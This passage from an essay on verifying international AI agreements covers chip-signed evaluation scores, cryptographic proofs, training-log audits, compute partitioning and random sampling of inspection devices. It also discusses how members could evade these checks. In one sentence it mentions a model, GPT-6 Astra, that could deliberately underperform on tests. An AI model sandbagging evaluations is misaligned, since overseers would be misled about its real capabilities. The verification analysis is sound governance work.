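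2. The developer supplies the weights in encrypted form, and the testers do the same with the questions.
3. The chip decrypts both inside the sealed area and runs the program.
4. The chip signs the score, together with a hash of the weights and the program, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.

When the members later use the model, their chips can sign another hash of its weights. If the two hashes match, it is the model that was tested. This deals with the AI version of the initialization problem, in which a developer submits a weaker model for testing and keeps the stronger one. A match may be hard to get, because developers often change a model between outside testing and release. The test also does not cover a second model that the members never disclose.

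An excluded state could supply the test material. The government with the ageing power grid could submit an encrypted copy of its control software and learn how often the model broke in, without seeing the attack or revealing the software to the members. The members would need some assurance that the software belonged to that government, because a hostile state could otherwise use the test to find out whether its neighbour's grid was vulnerable.

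This method requires everyone to trust the AI chip. Its designer, its manufacturer and the data centre's owner could each weaken the seal or copy the secret key, and for most frontier models all three may be companies in member states or their allies. Such features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security products of this kind. Scher and Thiergart reported that in late 2024 Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, and they expected a secure way of matching the tested model with the one in use to take one to four years to develop.

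Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute used some of this technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group. In 2026 the method was therefore good enough for a developer and an institute that broadly trusted each other, but not for a government that suspected a member state of cheating with the chip maker's help.

Cryptographers have a way to avoid trusting the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, like the sealed documents described earlier, and then computes a mathematical proof that a model with those weights gave the stated answers. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. But producing the proof takes vastly more computation than running the model, so the method has mostly suited models far smaller than frontier ones. Outsiders would still have to find out whether the members use the weights they committed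 to.

Neither method fixes a bad test. If a model deliberately underperforms, as GPT-6 Astra could, the chip will still sign the misleadingly low score.

### Did anyone train a model in secret?

A member that claims to have done no undeclared training has to account for its declared chips and show that it has no others.

For declared chips, it could keep a private log of everything they ran, with regular snapshots of each model in training. Inspectors would pick random segments of the log and repeat them on other computers to see whether they got the same result. Suppose that the member has invented 5% of the segments to cover for a secret training run, and that an invented segment always fails when somebody repeats it. If inspectors repeat 50 segments, the chance that they catch at least one is

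1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

If only 1% are invented, the chance is about 39%. In reality, a clever cheat might also invent segments that pass.

The log contains the member's most valuable secrets, so both sides have to trust the computers that repeat the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and guard the machines while the member controls everything that leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order" and estimate one to five years for the method as a whole.

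Scher and Thiergart also describe a cruder check that doesn't require access to any code. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange a great deal of data, whereas a few dozen to a few hundred chips can answer users' questions. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and allow only slow connections between groups. The chips could then still serve a chatbot but could not efficiently train a large model together. Outsiders would have to trust the networking equipment and the cameras guarding it, but not the AI chips. Scher and Thiergart thought this check could be ready in under a year. It would stop working if developers learned to train over slow connections, and it might also block permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video.

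Power meters are less useful for this claim than for the first. If a member declares 50 units and the meters have a 10% error, the member could hide 5 units, enough to train GPT-4 twenty-five times.

None of these checks covers a data centre that the member never declared. To rule one out, inspectors would have to track AI chips from the factory to the scrapyard and find those already sold. Otherwise they depend on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the GPT-4 paper. If each person on a secret project of that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one would. For a hand-picked team of 20, the chance would be 18%. Such small teams will become more practical as AI does more of the engineering.

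A member that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to detect it. If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a secret run at a declared site but a 30% chance at a hidden one, the member will build a hidden site, and the real chance of detection is about 30%. An excluded state should therefore ask how inspectors looked for hidden chips before it takes much comfort from a perfect record at the declared sites.

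### Who checks the device?

In December 2011, twelve states without nuclear weapons met the British and Norwegian researchers to discuss their work. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop*, they accepted that inspectors with limited access can never be completely certain, and asked "how much confidence is enough?" For an AI regime, the answer depends on the claim. A 30% chance of detection might deter a company that would lose its licence, but not a government that expected to win a war with a secret model.

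Somebody also has to certify the device. A Kenyan official who sees a green light learns nothing from it unless she knows it would have turned red if a member had cheated. If Kenya has no laboratory that can take the device apart, she has to rely on one in another country. The countries with the best laboratories are often members of the regime, so she may have to trust the members' engineers instead of their word.

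Baker and colleagues offer weaker states some reassurance by arguing that, in an agreement between the United States and China, a third country could assume each would watch the other closely out of self-interest. That assumption is sensible if the members are rivals. In a regime made up of the United States and its allies, however, every member might want to keep the same secret hidden, and an outsider could not count on any of them to expose it.

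Supporters of these methods can reply that outsiders could help the members design the device, as Norway did, and then choose at random which copies to use and which to examine. In the 2010 exercise, the inspectors drew two random sets of seals from the hosts' supply, took one set away to cut open, and had the hosts apply the other.

Random selection is likely to catch a host that has tampered with several of the copies. Suppose a member supplies 20 power meters, five of them rigged, and inspectors take ten at random to a laboratory. The chance that they miss all five is under 2%. If the member has rigged only one, the chance that they miss it is 50%, but it can't hide much with one meter. Drawing lots also requires no expertise, so Kenya can do it as well as Britain can. The method is weakest after the draw. In 2010 both sides lost sight of the chosen seals before the hosts applied them,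 so a cheat could have swapped them.

Random sampling does not help when every copy has the same flaw. If a chip's designer has put a backdoor in every chip, all the samples will look alike, and only someone who understands the design can recognise the problem. Joint design protects better against this, provided the outsiders' own engineers take part from the start. At the 2011 workshop, many of the visiting states thought inspections would be credible only if they were involved. Excluded states that can't each afford an expert team could share one, or send samples to laboratories in several countries that have no reason to collude.

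This reduces their dependence more for some devices than for others. A shared team could probably understand a power meter completely, as Norwegian and British engineers understood their gamma-ray detector. It would understand less of a leading AI chip, because the maker treats the design as a trade secret. Nobody can repair a flaw in the chip's hardware after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. For now, excluded states can check a compute limit largely with equipment they understand, but to confirm a secret test result they have to trust a chip that they did not design and cannot fully inspect.
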